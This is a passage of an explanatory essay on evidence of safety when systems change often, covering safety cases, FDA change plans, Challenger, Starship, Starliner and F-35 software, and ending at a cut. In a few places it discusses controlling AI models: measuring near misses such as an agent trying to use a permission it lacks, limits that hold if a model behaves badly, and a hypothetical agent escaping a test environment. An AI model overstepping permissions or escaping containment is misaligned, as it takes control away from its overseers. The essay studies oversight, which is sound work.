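### What a change does to earlier evidence

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version that ran for those hours. A repair may remove one fault and introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. Engineers can reuse the old evidence only if they have good grounds to believe that the change did no harm. If those grounds are to come from testing, they have to start counting hours again.

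Suppose a company runs its software on 10,000 machines around the clock. If it releases a new version every week, each version accumulates 1.68 million hours of operation, and a week without failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.8 per million hours. If it releases every six months and again sees no failures, the bound is about 0.07 per million hours. The slower schedule provides 26 times as much evidence about each version, but demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would still take nearly 70 times as many hours.

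Slow release therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. For the rarest failures, certifiers have to rely largely on analysis, independent review and designs that limit what a fault can do. How often a team can safely change its software then depends on how much of that work it can repeat each time. Altran can redo its proof of iFACTS overnight after a change, but the proof shows only that the code has certain properties, and people still have to review whether those properties are the right ones. Nobody can recreate years of operating experience overnight, which is one reason rocket builders freeze a design that has flown well.

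### The safety case

A safety case argues for a main claim, such as that rescue drones are acceptably safe to use in river rescues. Narrower claims support it, for example that the drones stay apart from each other and land safely if they lose contact. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as test results, proofs or inspection records, and a statement of the assumptions it depends on.

The safety case approach developed mainly in British regulation. The nuclear industry was already using safety cases when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and the government made this law in 1992. Operators now had to explain why their own platforms were safe, whereas before they could point to their compliance with detailed rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence later applied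 the same principle to software and asked contractors for a reliability case even at the bidding stage.

One argument for the change to safety cases is that certified products can still be lethal. In Panama in 2001, a certified radiation therapy machine gave patients fatal overdoses because of poorly engineered software. Safety cases also suit agile development because the order in which teams produce the evidence matters less.

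But the developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because those preparing it assumed that its long service record meant it was safe. An independent assessor has to look for reasons the argument might be wrong, which takes more skill than checking that a document is complete.

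### Approving changes before they happen

A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device may ordinarily have to apply to the FDA again. This is awkward for AI software, which developers improve by retraining it on new data. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

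The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

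A company that makes software to look for bleeding in brain scans might obtain permission to retrain it for additional scanners, provided that it still finds at least a stated share of bleeds in a fresh set of scans. The company could release updates much faster because the regulator would have settled the tests in advance. This permission would not allow the company to extend the software to detecting tumours.

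A general-purpose AI model fits this scheme poorly. Retraining can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to list, and a developer can't describe in advance an ability it doesn't expect. The plan would have to specify the model's permitted tasks and tools, and which actions need a person's approval. The developer could release a new version under the plan if it stayed within those limits and passed fixed tests for known dangers. Any new dangerous ability or wider permission would require a fresh decision.

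The tests would have the same statistical weakness as before. Ten thousand test tasks without a dangerous action support an upper bound of about three in 10,000 on the rate of such actions. That bound applies only if the tasks in use are like those in the test and the model behaves as it did under test. It is far too weak for catastrophic actions, so the plan would need limits that hold even if the model behaves badly.

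### Keeping the safety case up to date

The alternative is to revise the safety case whenever the system changes. In *Agile Development of Critical Software* (2012), Górski and Łukasiewicz proposed that teams add to the safety argument in each iteration and link every claim to its current evidence. Their paper was a research plan and reported no results. The SafeScrum researchers came to a similar view after seeing safety cases arrive months late, and published a book, *The Agile Safety Case*, in 2018. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser track how far a project is from being safe to release, which they call "safety debt".

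With such links, a developer who changes one component can see which claims depend on it and which evidence to renew. Developers can also keep updating the safety case after release. Those who follow UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, attach measurements to the claims in the safety case. If a claim depends on the vehicle detecting pedestrians reliably, data from the road should show whether it does. When a measurement falls outside its limit, the claim no longer holds, and the company has to restrict the vehicle or find new support for the claim.

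Tracing is much harder for an AI model whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Retraining may change the whole model, so even when developers mean to change only one behaviour, they can't assume that claims about the others still hold. They would have to test those claims again for every version. Claims about the model's surroundings are more durable. A model with no access to a weapon's firing controls will still have none after retraining, as long as the access controls stay the same and the new version can't get around them. OpenAI, which introduced safety cases for its frontier models in 2026, faces this difficulty with each new model.

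An up-to-date safety case also needs someone with the authority to withdraw approval when a claim fails. Otherwise, staff could update the document to record the failure while the system stayed in use. Measurements from operation often reveal a false claim only after something has gone wrong. Where a failure could be catastrophic, a developer would therefore have to measure near misses, such as an agent trying to use a permission it doesn't have, and decide before release how many would be enough to shut the system down.

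## NASA's shuttle and SpaceX's rockets

A long record with an unchanged design is good evidence of safety, but people can misread it. NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times with a faulty booster joint before the fault destroyed Challenger in January 1986. SpaceX expects to lose rockets during development and changes the design after each loss. It also operates the only American spacecraft now carrying crews to the International Space Station, so people often cite it as proof that fast iteration can be safe.

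### Challenger and the moving limit

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. In a 1977 test, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found that pressure opened the joint slightly, although their analysis had predicted that it would close. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident, Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray also drafted two memos, which the branch chief sent to more senior managers in 1978 and 1979, apparently without getting an answer.

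The designers had assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. This turned out to be the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint, so later damage there looked mild. Staff did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, NASA managers formally accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, but the shuttle kept flying with the same joint. As flights produced more damage, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

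On the evening before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because the forecast cold might keep the O-rings from sealing. Their managers first agreed, then reversed the advice during a teleconference with NASA. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that the engineers still objected, and would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known.

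The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as an example of misconduct, in which managers under pressure had knowingly broken rules. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes choosing the three most controversial apparent violations and discovering, in the thirteenth month, that all three decisions had followed NASA's rules. Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of over 122,000 pages. Engineers who found damage formally recorded it as a possible danger, studied it, and judged it acceptable. The shuttle flew again, and that judgement became the standard for assessing later damage. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

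The two accounts imply different remedies. If the officials at the top lacked information, NASA needed better reporting. But if the people closest to the problem sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, better reporting would mostly have passed on their reassurance. Each account is probably right about a different group. Better reporting would have helped the top officials, while the engineers and managers who knew the history needed someone to keep comparing the damage with the original design, which allowed none.

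In 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. The shuttle's requirements did not allow foam to come off, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images, and that NASA had come to accept it much as it had accepted the damaged rings. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter making this comparison, so the comparison is not fully independent support for her theory, though the record of foam strikes doesn't depend on the theory.

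NASA did iterate between flights. Its engineers inspected the boosters, ran tests and changed the putty that protected the O-rings. But they left the joint unchanged and revised how much damage they considered acceptable. Each safe return showed only that the fault was sometimes survivable, but it seemed to confirm the new limit. If a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, a programme still has a 38% chance of completing 24 flights. The earlier flights had also all launched at about 53°F or warmer, while Challenger launched at about 36°F. Software teams can fall into the same habit when an automated test fails intermittently and they rerun it until it passes.

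### Starship's fifteen flights

SpaceX builds test vehicles cheaply, flies them before its engineers have resolved every doubt, and uses what they learn to improve the next vehicle. It is using this method for Starship, a reusable rocket with a booster and an upper stage called the ship. Short hops began in 2019. Starting in December 2020, SpaceX lost four ships in a row on higher test flights before one landed and stayed intact. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023.

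| Flights | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2023 | Rocket lost on the way up both times |
| 3–6 | 2024 | Ship lost on re-entry on Flight 3, then three controlled splashdowns; launch tower caught a booster on Flight 5 |
| 7–9 | January–May 2025 | New version of the ship; two lost on the way up, one after losing control in space |
| 10–11 | August and October 2025 | Ship and booster made controlled splashdowns |
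| 12–13 | May and July 2026 | Third version; ships splashed down under control, boosters hit the water at high speed |
| 14 | September 28, 2026 | First to reach orbit; released 26 satellites, but an engine failure shortened the mission |
| 15 | November 13, 2026 | Released 26 satellites; tower caught a returning ship for the first time |

On Flight 15, SpaceX hoped to catch the booster too. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that it came down in the Gulf of Mexico, while PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that it exploded.

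The method has clearly produced progress, and ships of the first version were returning reliably by the end of 2024. SpaceX then redesigned the ship and lost the next three. The redesign may well have been necessary, but it made the earlier successes much weaker evidence about the new vehicle, just as a software change weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

SpaceX paid for the rockets, but other people bore some of the damage and risk. On Flight 1, the engines tore up the launch pad and scattered concrete and dust over the surrounding area. SpaceX was also testing the system that destroys a rocket if it goes off course, one of the public's main protections, and that system took about 40 seconds to work.

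Debris from Flight 7 fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands in January 2025. Air traffic controllers kept aircraft out of the area, and several had to divert because they were running low on fuel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, required SpaceX to investigate, but allowed Flight 8 before the investigation was complete. Flight 8's ship also broke up, on March 6. The FAA halted departures at four Florida airports, and the failure disrupted about 240 flights.

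For Flight 9, the FAA extended the zone closed to aircraft from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch outside peak travel hours. British officials, whose government is responsible for the islands, had asked the United States to consider moving the launch or changing its path. In the same month, the FAA raised its annual limit on Starship launches from Texas to 25, up from five. By May 2026, SpaceX was using a more southerly route, so that debris would be more likely to fall into open sea.

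Nobody was injured, and the larger zone made passengers safer by keeping aircraft away from the rocket. But it also caused delays for airlines and travellers, who had not agreed to take part in the tests and gained little from them. Short raised this distributional problem with Wildavsky's case for trial and error.

### Freezing the design before carrying crew

SpaceX also changed its Falcon 9 rapidly in the rocket's early years. It learned to land boosters by experimenting with ones that had already finished their part of a customer's launch, so a crash landing did not affect the customer's mission. But a Falcon 9 carrying NASA cargo broke up in 2015, and another exploded on the launch pad in 2016, destroying a customer's satellite.

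NASA would not let astronauts fly on a rocket that was still changing like this. It required SpaceX to fly the final version seven times in a frozen configuration, a design the company may not change without new approval, so that evidence about it stays valid. Seven successful flights alone rule out only failure rates above about one in three, and NASA wanted the chance of losing a crew to be no higher than one in 270. It therefore relied mainly on engineering analysis, component tests and its own reviews. The seven flights showed whether the rocket behaved as the analysis predicted.

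The new Crew Dragon capsule flew to the space station without a crew in March 2019. Six weeks after its return, the capsule exploded on a test stand as SpaceX was about to fire its escape engines. A leaking valve had let liquid oxidiser into a helium line. When the system pressurised, helium drove the liquid into a titanium valve so hard that the titanium ignited. Engineers had not expected titanium to burn under those conditions. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that stay sealed until the system pressurises.

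Neither the reviews nor a successful flight had revealed the fault. On a crewed flight, it could have destroyed the capsule just as the astronauts tried to escape a failing rocket. Ground testing is therefore a good place for a fast test-and-fix loop. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by NASA's inspector general, reports that Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026.

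### Starliner's unexplained faults

In 2014, NASA awarded SpaceX $2.6 billion and Boeing $4.2 billion to develop separate crew capsules. Boeing had far more experience with human spaceflight, but its capsule, Starliner, had propulsion problems on every flight.

| Mission | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| First test, no crew, December 2019 | Wrong clock reading led to excessive thruster firing; ten thrusters failed |
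| Launch attempt, August 2021 | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut |
| Second test, no crew, May 2022 | Three thrusters failed |
| Crewed test, June 2024 | Five thrusters failed near the space station, with a temporary loss of full control |
| Return without the crew, September 2024 | A thruster failed, leaving no backup for steering in one direction |

Engineers knew before the first flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule that its thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, according to the investigators' report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter to staff that inquiries after the earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as unexplained (NASASpaceflight (2026)). Some staff felt that NASA had to show the capsule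 was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. The burden of proof was reversed in much the same way before Challenger. Michael Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident, sees many of the same problems in the Starliner case.

Schedules added pressure. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme had a launch planned within the next six months. A team in that position always seems nearly finished, so any large repair looks like a serious delay.

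The investigators identified three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach and did not learn enough about the vehicle. Boeing had not done enough engineering on how the vehicle's parts would work together. NASA also wanted two successful providers, which made the programme more willing to accept risk. NASA OIG adds that the agency was overconfident because Boeing was experienced and used parts that had flown before. But a part's good record in one spacecraft is weak evidence of how it will behave in another that makes it hotter.

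Starliner shows that an established contractor, formal reviews and years of delay don't guarantee safety. It is a weaker test of NASA's traditional methods, because NASA had relaxed its supervision. But light supervision can't fully explain Starliner's problems, since SpaceX worked under the same programme. Boeing also tested the first mission's software in segments without running the whole mission from start to finish, a test that agile teams consider basic.

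NASA eventually became cautious. It brought the Starliner capsule back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon, 286 days after leaving on what they expected to be a 10-day trip. Wanting two providers had encouraged NASA to accept Starliner's risks, but having a second one also gave it a safe way to bring the crew home.

In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman said the classification reflected the cost and the possible consequences, and did not mean the flight was comparable to Challenger or Columbia. The investigators finished their report in November 2025, the month before Isaacman took office, which lessens the concern that he might favour SpaceX, having flown twice on its Crew Dragon.

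NASA and Boeing plan another uncrewed Starliner flight in December or January and hope to carry astronauts in mid-2028, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Boeing is replacing or redesigning the faulty thruster valves. Isaacman has said that NASA will not fly another crew until engineers understand and correct the causes.

### Does SpaceX prove that iteration is safe?

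SpaceX's record is good evidence that a company can learn from repeated failures and then build a spacecraft that NASA trusts with astronauts. But SpaceX stopped freely changing the rocket before it carried people. The company still changes Starship between flights, and Starship has never carried anyone.

SpaceX is also famous partly because it survived. The first three launches of its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed, and the company had almost run out of money when the fourth reached orbit in 2008. If that launch had failed too, few people would now cite SpaceX as a model. Comparing SpaceX with Boeing doesn't solve this problem, because two companies can differ in many ways besides how quickly they iterate.

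Rocket tests also suit trial and error unusually well. A failure is usually obvious within seconds, and instruments record much of what led to it. Engineers can calculate where debris might fall, and the authorities can clear the area. As long as the boundary of that area is right, the team can tolerate being wrong about almost everything inside it. SpaceX can also build another rocket after losing one. Its success is much weaker support for releasing early when a failure may go unnoticed or could spread without a known limit.

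### From shuttle engineers to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies, drawing on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. The 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. One of the four mechanisms the paper identifies is "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

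| Mechanism | Historical example | Suggested parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Shuttle engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition makes safety tests look like obstacles to release |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the damaged O-rings seem more acceptable | Uneventful releases count as evidence for the next, more capable model |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings at Three Mile Island did not reach people who could act on them | Safety teams' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release |
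| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis for the FAA | Companies write their own safety policies and test their own models |

The most persuasive parallel concerns past success. A model's record of causing no disaster is weak evidence that a more capable successor with more tools and permissions will be safe, much as successful warm-weather launches were weak evidence that a cold one would be. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that each new generation have its own evidence of safety. They also want staged releases to widen only when there is positive evidence that this is safe, and the person who can stop a release to be independent of the managers who want it to go ahead. Web companies' automated releases usually widen unless an alarm goes off, so stopping one requires evidence of danger, as stopping a launch did at NASA before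 Challenger.

The evidence that AI companies are already drifting in this way is much weaker. All three historical cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how a mechanism works, but not how often it leads to an accident. Competitive pressure and confidence from past success are also common in organisations that never have a disaster. Aircraft carrier crews worked under pressure, and Crew Dragon's managers had deadlines. The Berkeley group's studies had the opposite weakness, because they covered only organisations with good records.

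Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". When safety researchers leave or a company revises its safety policy, standards may be slipping, or the company may be learning. They suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' announcements. This would help, but findings and announcements often coincide, since a rival's new model can also reveal a new danger.

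They are less careful when they claim that the mechanisms appeared separately in the historical cases and now appear together in AI. By their own account, both production pressure and false assurance influenced the Challenger decision, so their claim that AI companies face an unusually bad combination needs more support.

Vaughan's own method is a useful check on the analogy. Vaughan explains each case in detail before comparing it with others, because a case may turn out not to be an example of what the researcher expected, as happened with Challenger. Vaughan could discover this initial mistake because the government had made NASA release its internal records. Barkett and colleagues had only published sources on the AI companies, so they could not see whether staff had accepted a warning sign, investigated it properly or never noticed it.

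The Starliner inquiry suggests a way to get better evidence before anyone dies. Its investigators examined a near miss, interviewed 66 people about how they had made decisions, and traced the thruster problem back through earlier flights. An outside team with similar access to an AI company could start with an incident in which an agent escaped a test environment, then find out whether staff had seen milder versions before, what they had decided about them, and whether the limit on what they would accept had moved.

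## The F-35 and the Pentagon's rules for fast software and AI

NASA made SpaceX stop changing its rocket before astronauts flew on it. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, now wants new software versions at least once a year, even for weapons, and has extended the policy to AI models. For decades it had fixed a specification and waited years for software that met it. Its best-documented attempt at frequent releases is the F-35 fighter, whose developers made far more software versions than planned and still delivered late.

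### Why the Pentagon wanted faster software

In late 2017 Congress asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to study how the military could streamline its rules for developing and buying software. The board's study, *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), reported that most projects spent years writing requirements before choosing a contractor and building to those requirements. By the time the software reached its users, their needs and the enemy's tactics had often changed. Another advisory board had made much the same complaint in 1987.

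The board wanted programs to field a first version within six months and improvements every three months after that. It called speed and cycle time the most important measures for managing software, and argued that "Faster is more secure", partly because quick releases expose problems earlier. One of its models was Facebook, whose staged releases could follow one another within hours.

But the board made an exception for software closely tied to custom hardware, such as a fighter's flight electronics or engine controls. This software needs extensive analysis and testing in simulators and on ground rigs before anyone installs it in a working system. Much of the F-35's software is of this kind.

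In 2020 the Pentagon created a new set of purchasing rules, the software acquisition pathway (DoD Instruction 5000.87). A team first gives users a minimum viable product, a basic version they can try out. If that is not good enough for real operations, the team builds a "minimum viable capability release". According to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, these programmes are exempt from the rules for major weapon programmes, however much they cost. For ordinary applications, the first usable release must reach operations within a year of the first spending, after suitable operational testing, and Defense Acquisition University says later releases must follow at least annually. Tate and Bailey, in *When Is It Feasible (or Desirable) to Use the Software Acquisition Pathway?*, note that the first release must also be secure and suitable for operational use. A team writing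 planning software for ordinary computers can probably do all this in a year, but a team whose program needs a processor that does not exist yet cannot.

Security approval was another source of delay. Traditionally, an official authorises a system for up to three years on the basis of a written assessment, and a major change can require a new assessment. Under a continuous authorisation to operate, which the Pentagon's chief information officer defined in 2022, the official approves the team's development process, monitoring and cyber defences. The team can then release new versions without seeking approval each time. The FDA also approves changes to medical devices in advance, but it approves particular changes and the tests they must pass. The Pentagon's authorisation covers only cybersecurity, so an authorised program could still identify a friendly aircraft as hostile.

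### Thirteen versions instead of three

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter, for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for 19 other countries. In 2018 the programme planned to add 66 capabilities by 2026, including new weapons and better radar, in an upgrade called Block 4. It intended to deliver the software in small increments, originally every six months.

The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), compares the last three software releases for jets that have the older computer system.

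| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | None by September 2025 |
| First test flight to release | 13 months | 13 months | Over 45 months |
| All planned capabilities included | Yes | No | No |

Release 30R07 arrived on time because the programme left some capabilities out. Agile teams do this deliberately because they expect a smaller release now to be more useful than a complete one later. Release 30R08 was both late and incomplete. After nearly four years of pilots flying each version and developers fixing the problems, DOT&E concluded that the programme was "failing to deliver on the expectations of its agile development framework".

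In February 2024 the operational test team, which includes British and Australian members, halted its testing of 30R08. DOT&E cited instability, missing capabilities and newly discovered faults. The team allowed limited testing to resume in October. During fiscal 2025 it wrote 17 deficiency reports, six in the most severe category, though it found the latest version more stable.

Many of the 17 faults were in functions that had worked in earlier versions. This is more worrying than the number of faults, because it means each new version could undo some of the progress of the last. Agile teams rely on automated tests to catch such breakages, and DOT&E took the breakages as a sign that the F-35's developers were not doing enough of this testing.

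The developers also had little information about failures in flight, whereas a web company usually learns of a software crash within seconds. When the software that runs the F-35's sensors and displays malfunctions, a pilot may have to restart it in the air, which could be disastrous in combat. The plane's maintenance system can't log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended not to mention them after landing.

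### New jets that could not fight

The next upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), gave new F-35s a faster processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. It was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025), but the software was so unstable that the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets for a year. Lockheed kept building the jets and parked them at its sites.

*F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, explains how the programme got out of this position. Officials worried that one accident could damage many of the over 100 fighters parked together at the contractor's facilities. In July 2024 they began accepting jets that could be flown for training but not in combat, and withheld about $5 million of the price of each. Developers had made the software more stable partly by switching off combat functions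 that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 158 TR-3 jets, none of them fit for combat.

Lockheed's view was more favorable. In June 2025 one of its vice-presidents told reporters that TR-3 now operated consistently for the pilot and needed one government approval before it could formally count as combat-capable. The F-35 programme office also complained, in a statement quoted in Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*, that DOT&E had listed shortcomings in a report without paying enough attention to the repairs. Neither statement really contradicts the test results, since a stable computer can still lack the functions a pilot needs in a fight. Some press reports have made TR-3 look worse than DOT&E did by calling it "predominantly unusable". DOT&E used that phrase for 30R08, the software for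 the older computers, and meant that it was mostly unusable for further operational tests.

GAO found that Lockheed delivered all 110 of its 2024 jets late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The estimated cost of the Block 4 upgrade had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. The programme has since reduced the upgrade and does not expect to finish even the smaller version before 2031.

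The share of time that US F-35s could perform all their missions also fell, from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to new jets waiting for software. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion, so the figures don't establish how much of the drop software caused.

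### Did agile development fail?

Some of the trouble had little to do with software development methods. The TR-3 processor's design was immature, and its supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. Test pilots found that TR-3 started unreliably because of flaws in both its software and hardware. Shorter programming cycles can't fix a defective chip, and even Jez Humble made an exception to frequent release for software that depends on new hardware.

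The programme also had too few suitable aircraft to test its versions quickly. Realistic combat trials need eight F-35s in the air or ready to fly, so the test team needs about twelve with the right equipment. Late funding and contracts left it with fewer. Most of the jets that developers used for early testing had already received the TR-3 computers, so combat test pilots spent much of fiscal 2025 flying unfinished versions of 30R08 to help find faults. Developers would normally do this work before handing the software over.

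A good simulator could have relieved the shortage. The F-35 program has a simulator in which pilots can fly missions too complex or dangerous to stage over a test range, but GAO found it was about a year behind the jets in service. The testers did not expect to have an approved simulation of 30R08 until early fiscal 2027, about five years after that software first flew. The F-35's developers often had to wait for an aircraft to test their software, whereas Altran's engineers could repeat the mathematical proof for their air traffic software overnight.

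The production schedule added pressure to accept unfinished jets. The programme chose to develop the F-35 while mass-producing it, and kept planning high production rates although TR-3 was not ready, so every month of delay put more unfinished jets in storage. Officials told GAO that the first TR-3 jet was a form of minimum viable product because pilots could train in it. GAO disagreed because the services had paid most of the price of a jet that was not capable of combat. It also found that the programme decided the contents of its increments in advance, much as a traditional project would.

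These facts suggest that the programme adopted agile's schedule without most of what makes the schedule achievable. But this defence of agile deserves some suspicion, because a supporter can explain away any failed project by saying it wasn't properly agile. GAO's preferred methods come from studying leading companies, so they rest on cases chosen for their success, as does the Berkeley research on aircraft carriers. The Pentagon replied to GAO that a minimum viable product does not suit the F-35's engine and cooling upgrade, because the parts depend too closely on one another. That objection is reasonable and probably applies to some of the jet's software too.

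The case for the traditional method is no stronger. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that this average is rising.

From a safety point of view, the F-35's software record shows mainly delay and waste. The test team stopped work on unstable software and paused most testing for eight months, although the release was already a year late. DOT&E has also refused to treat the TR-3 jets as tested. These checks slowed the programme, but they also kept unproven software from being treated as ready for combat.

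### More speed and fewer testers

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for all software in weapon programmes. Programmes have been slow to adopt it. Of the costly programmes GAO reviewed in 2026, 51 reported using modern methods such as agile, but only three of those used the pathway. GAO warned that the Pentagon may be unable to supervise the other 48 properly, because their rules for setting requirements generally assume that a programme will deliver everything at once.

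The programmes are also losing the people who would do the supervising. GAO asked 48 programmes about their staff, and 37 reported cuts. One office lost 38% of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, has shrunk at the same time. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued detailed procedures for the operational testing of software, including software embedded in weapons (DoD, 2024). In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, which is responsible for those procedures, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon. The services run their own tests, but they also want the weapons they have ordered, and much of the best evidence about the F-35's software comes from DOT&E. The office is still as blunt in its latest report as in earlier ones, but the cuts leave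 fewer people to examine software that is supposed to change more often.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 goes further and directs the military to deploy new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", where AI systems do not reliably do what their makers and users intend.

This is probably right for some uses. If an AI model that drafts supply requests makes a mistake, a clerk will catch it, and the military gains nothing by waiting a year for a better model. But the strategy applies the same comparison to every use, although errors do far more harm in some uses than in others. It also leaves little time to find rare errors. Suppose testers run a new model through 10,000 realistic decisions a day for 30 days and see no dangerous mistakes. They could be 95% confident that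 such mistakes occur less than once in 100,000 decisions. If the military then used the model for 100,000 decisions a day, that result would be compatible with almost one dangerous mistake every day. Under the 30-day rule, the military would probably replace the model before experience had improved the estimate.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is much more cautious. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. If such a weapon's software changes after operational testing, testers must check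 that the safety features still work, and any new behaviour needs further testing.

Doing all this within 30 days would be very hard for a retrained AI model, since retraining can change behaviour almost anywhere. The directive also applies to weapons, and a model that only advises a person may fall outside it. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that an AI model on an F-35 had produced its own identification of a contact during a flight and shown it on the pilot's display. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but may have no independent way to check the model's identification when there are only seconds to act, a problem that Patriot missile crews have already faced with fatal results.

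### What the war in Ukraine adds

Supporters of fast software development have a strong argument that an enemy is trying to make military systems fail, which doesn't apply to reactors or trains. A reactor's hazards stay much the same from year to year, so operators can leave a proven design alone, but in war a proven design becomes less effective as the enemy studies it.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, at first hit its target about 70% of the time in Ukraine. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had learned to jam its guidance, it hit 6% of the time. If its makers could update it only once a year, it would be nearly useless for most of that year. Soldiers would have to fire many more shells or get closer to the enemy, and some would die as a result. Delaying an update for more tests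 can therefore be more dangerous than releasing it sooner. Ukrainian drone units have adapted by changing radio frequencies and control software within weeks or days, often with engineers working close to the front.

The example supports fast updates against jamming more strongly than it supports fast updates to everything. A small drone may cost a few hundred dollars. If a new version fails, the crew sees it crash, tells the engineers, and launches another. Web companies release software many times a day under similar conditions. An F-35 costs tens of millions of dollars and carries a pilot. A fault in an identification program may also go unnoticed until the program identifies an airliner or a friendly jet as a target, and the resulting deaths could draw another country into the war.

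Speed also causes problems when it is the main measure of success, as the Defense Innovation Board wanted it to be. The F-35 programme could report new versions, on-time releases and delivered jets while pilots gained very little. Attackers can exploit haste too, because every channel that lets engineers change a weapon quickly also gives them a way in.

How soon an update should go out therefore depends on which part of the weapon it changes. A missile's resistance to jamming may need an update this week, while its rules for telling friend from foe can stay fixed until testers have checked a new version. This works only if changing one cannot affect the other. CrowdStrike's engineers believed they were sending out harmless data, but it crashed millions of computers.

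### Who may change a deployed model

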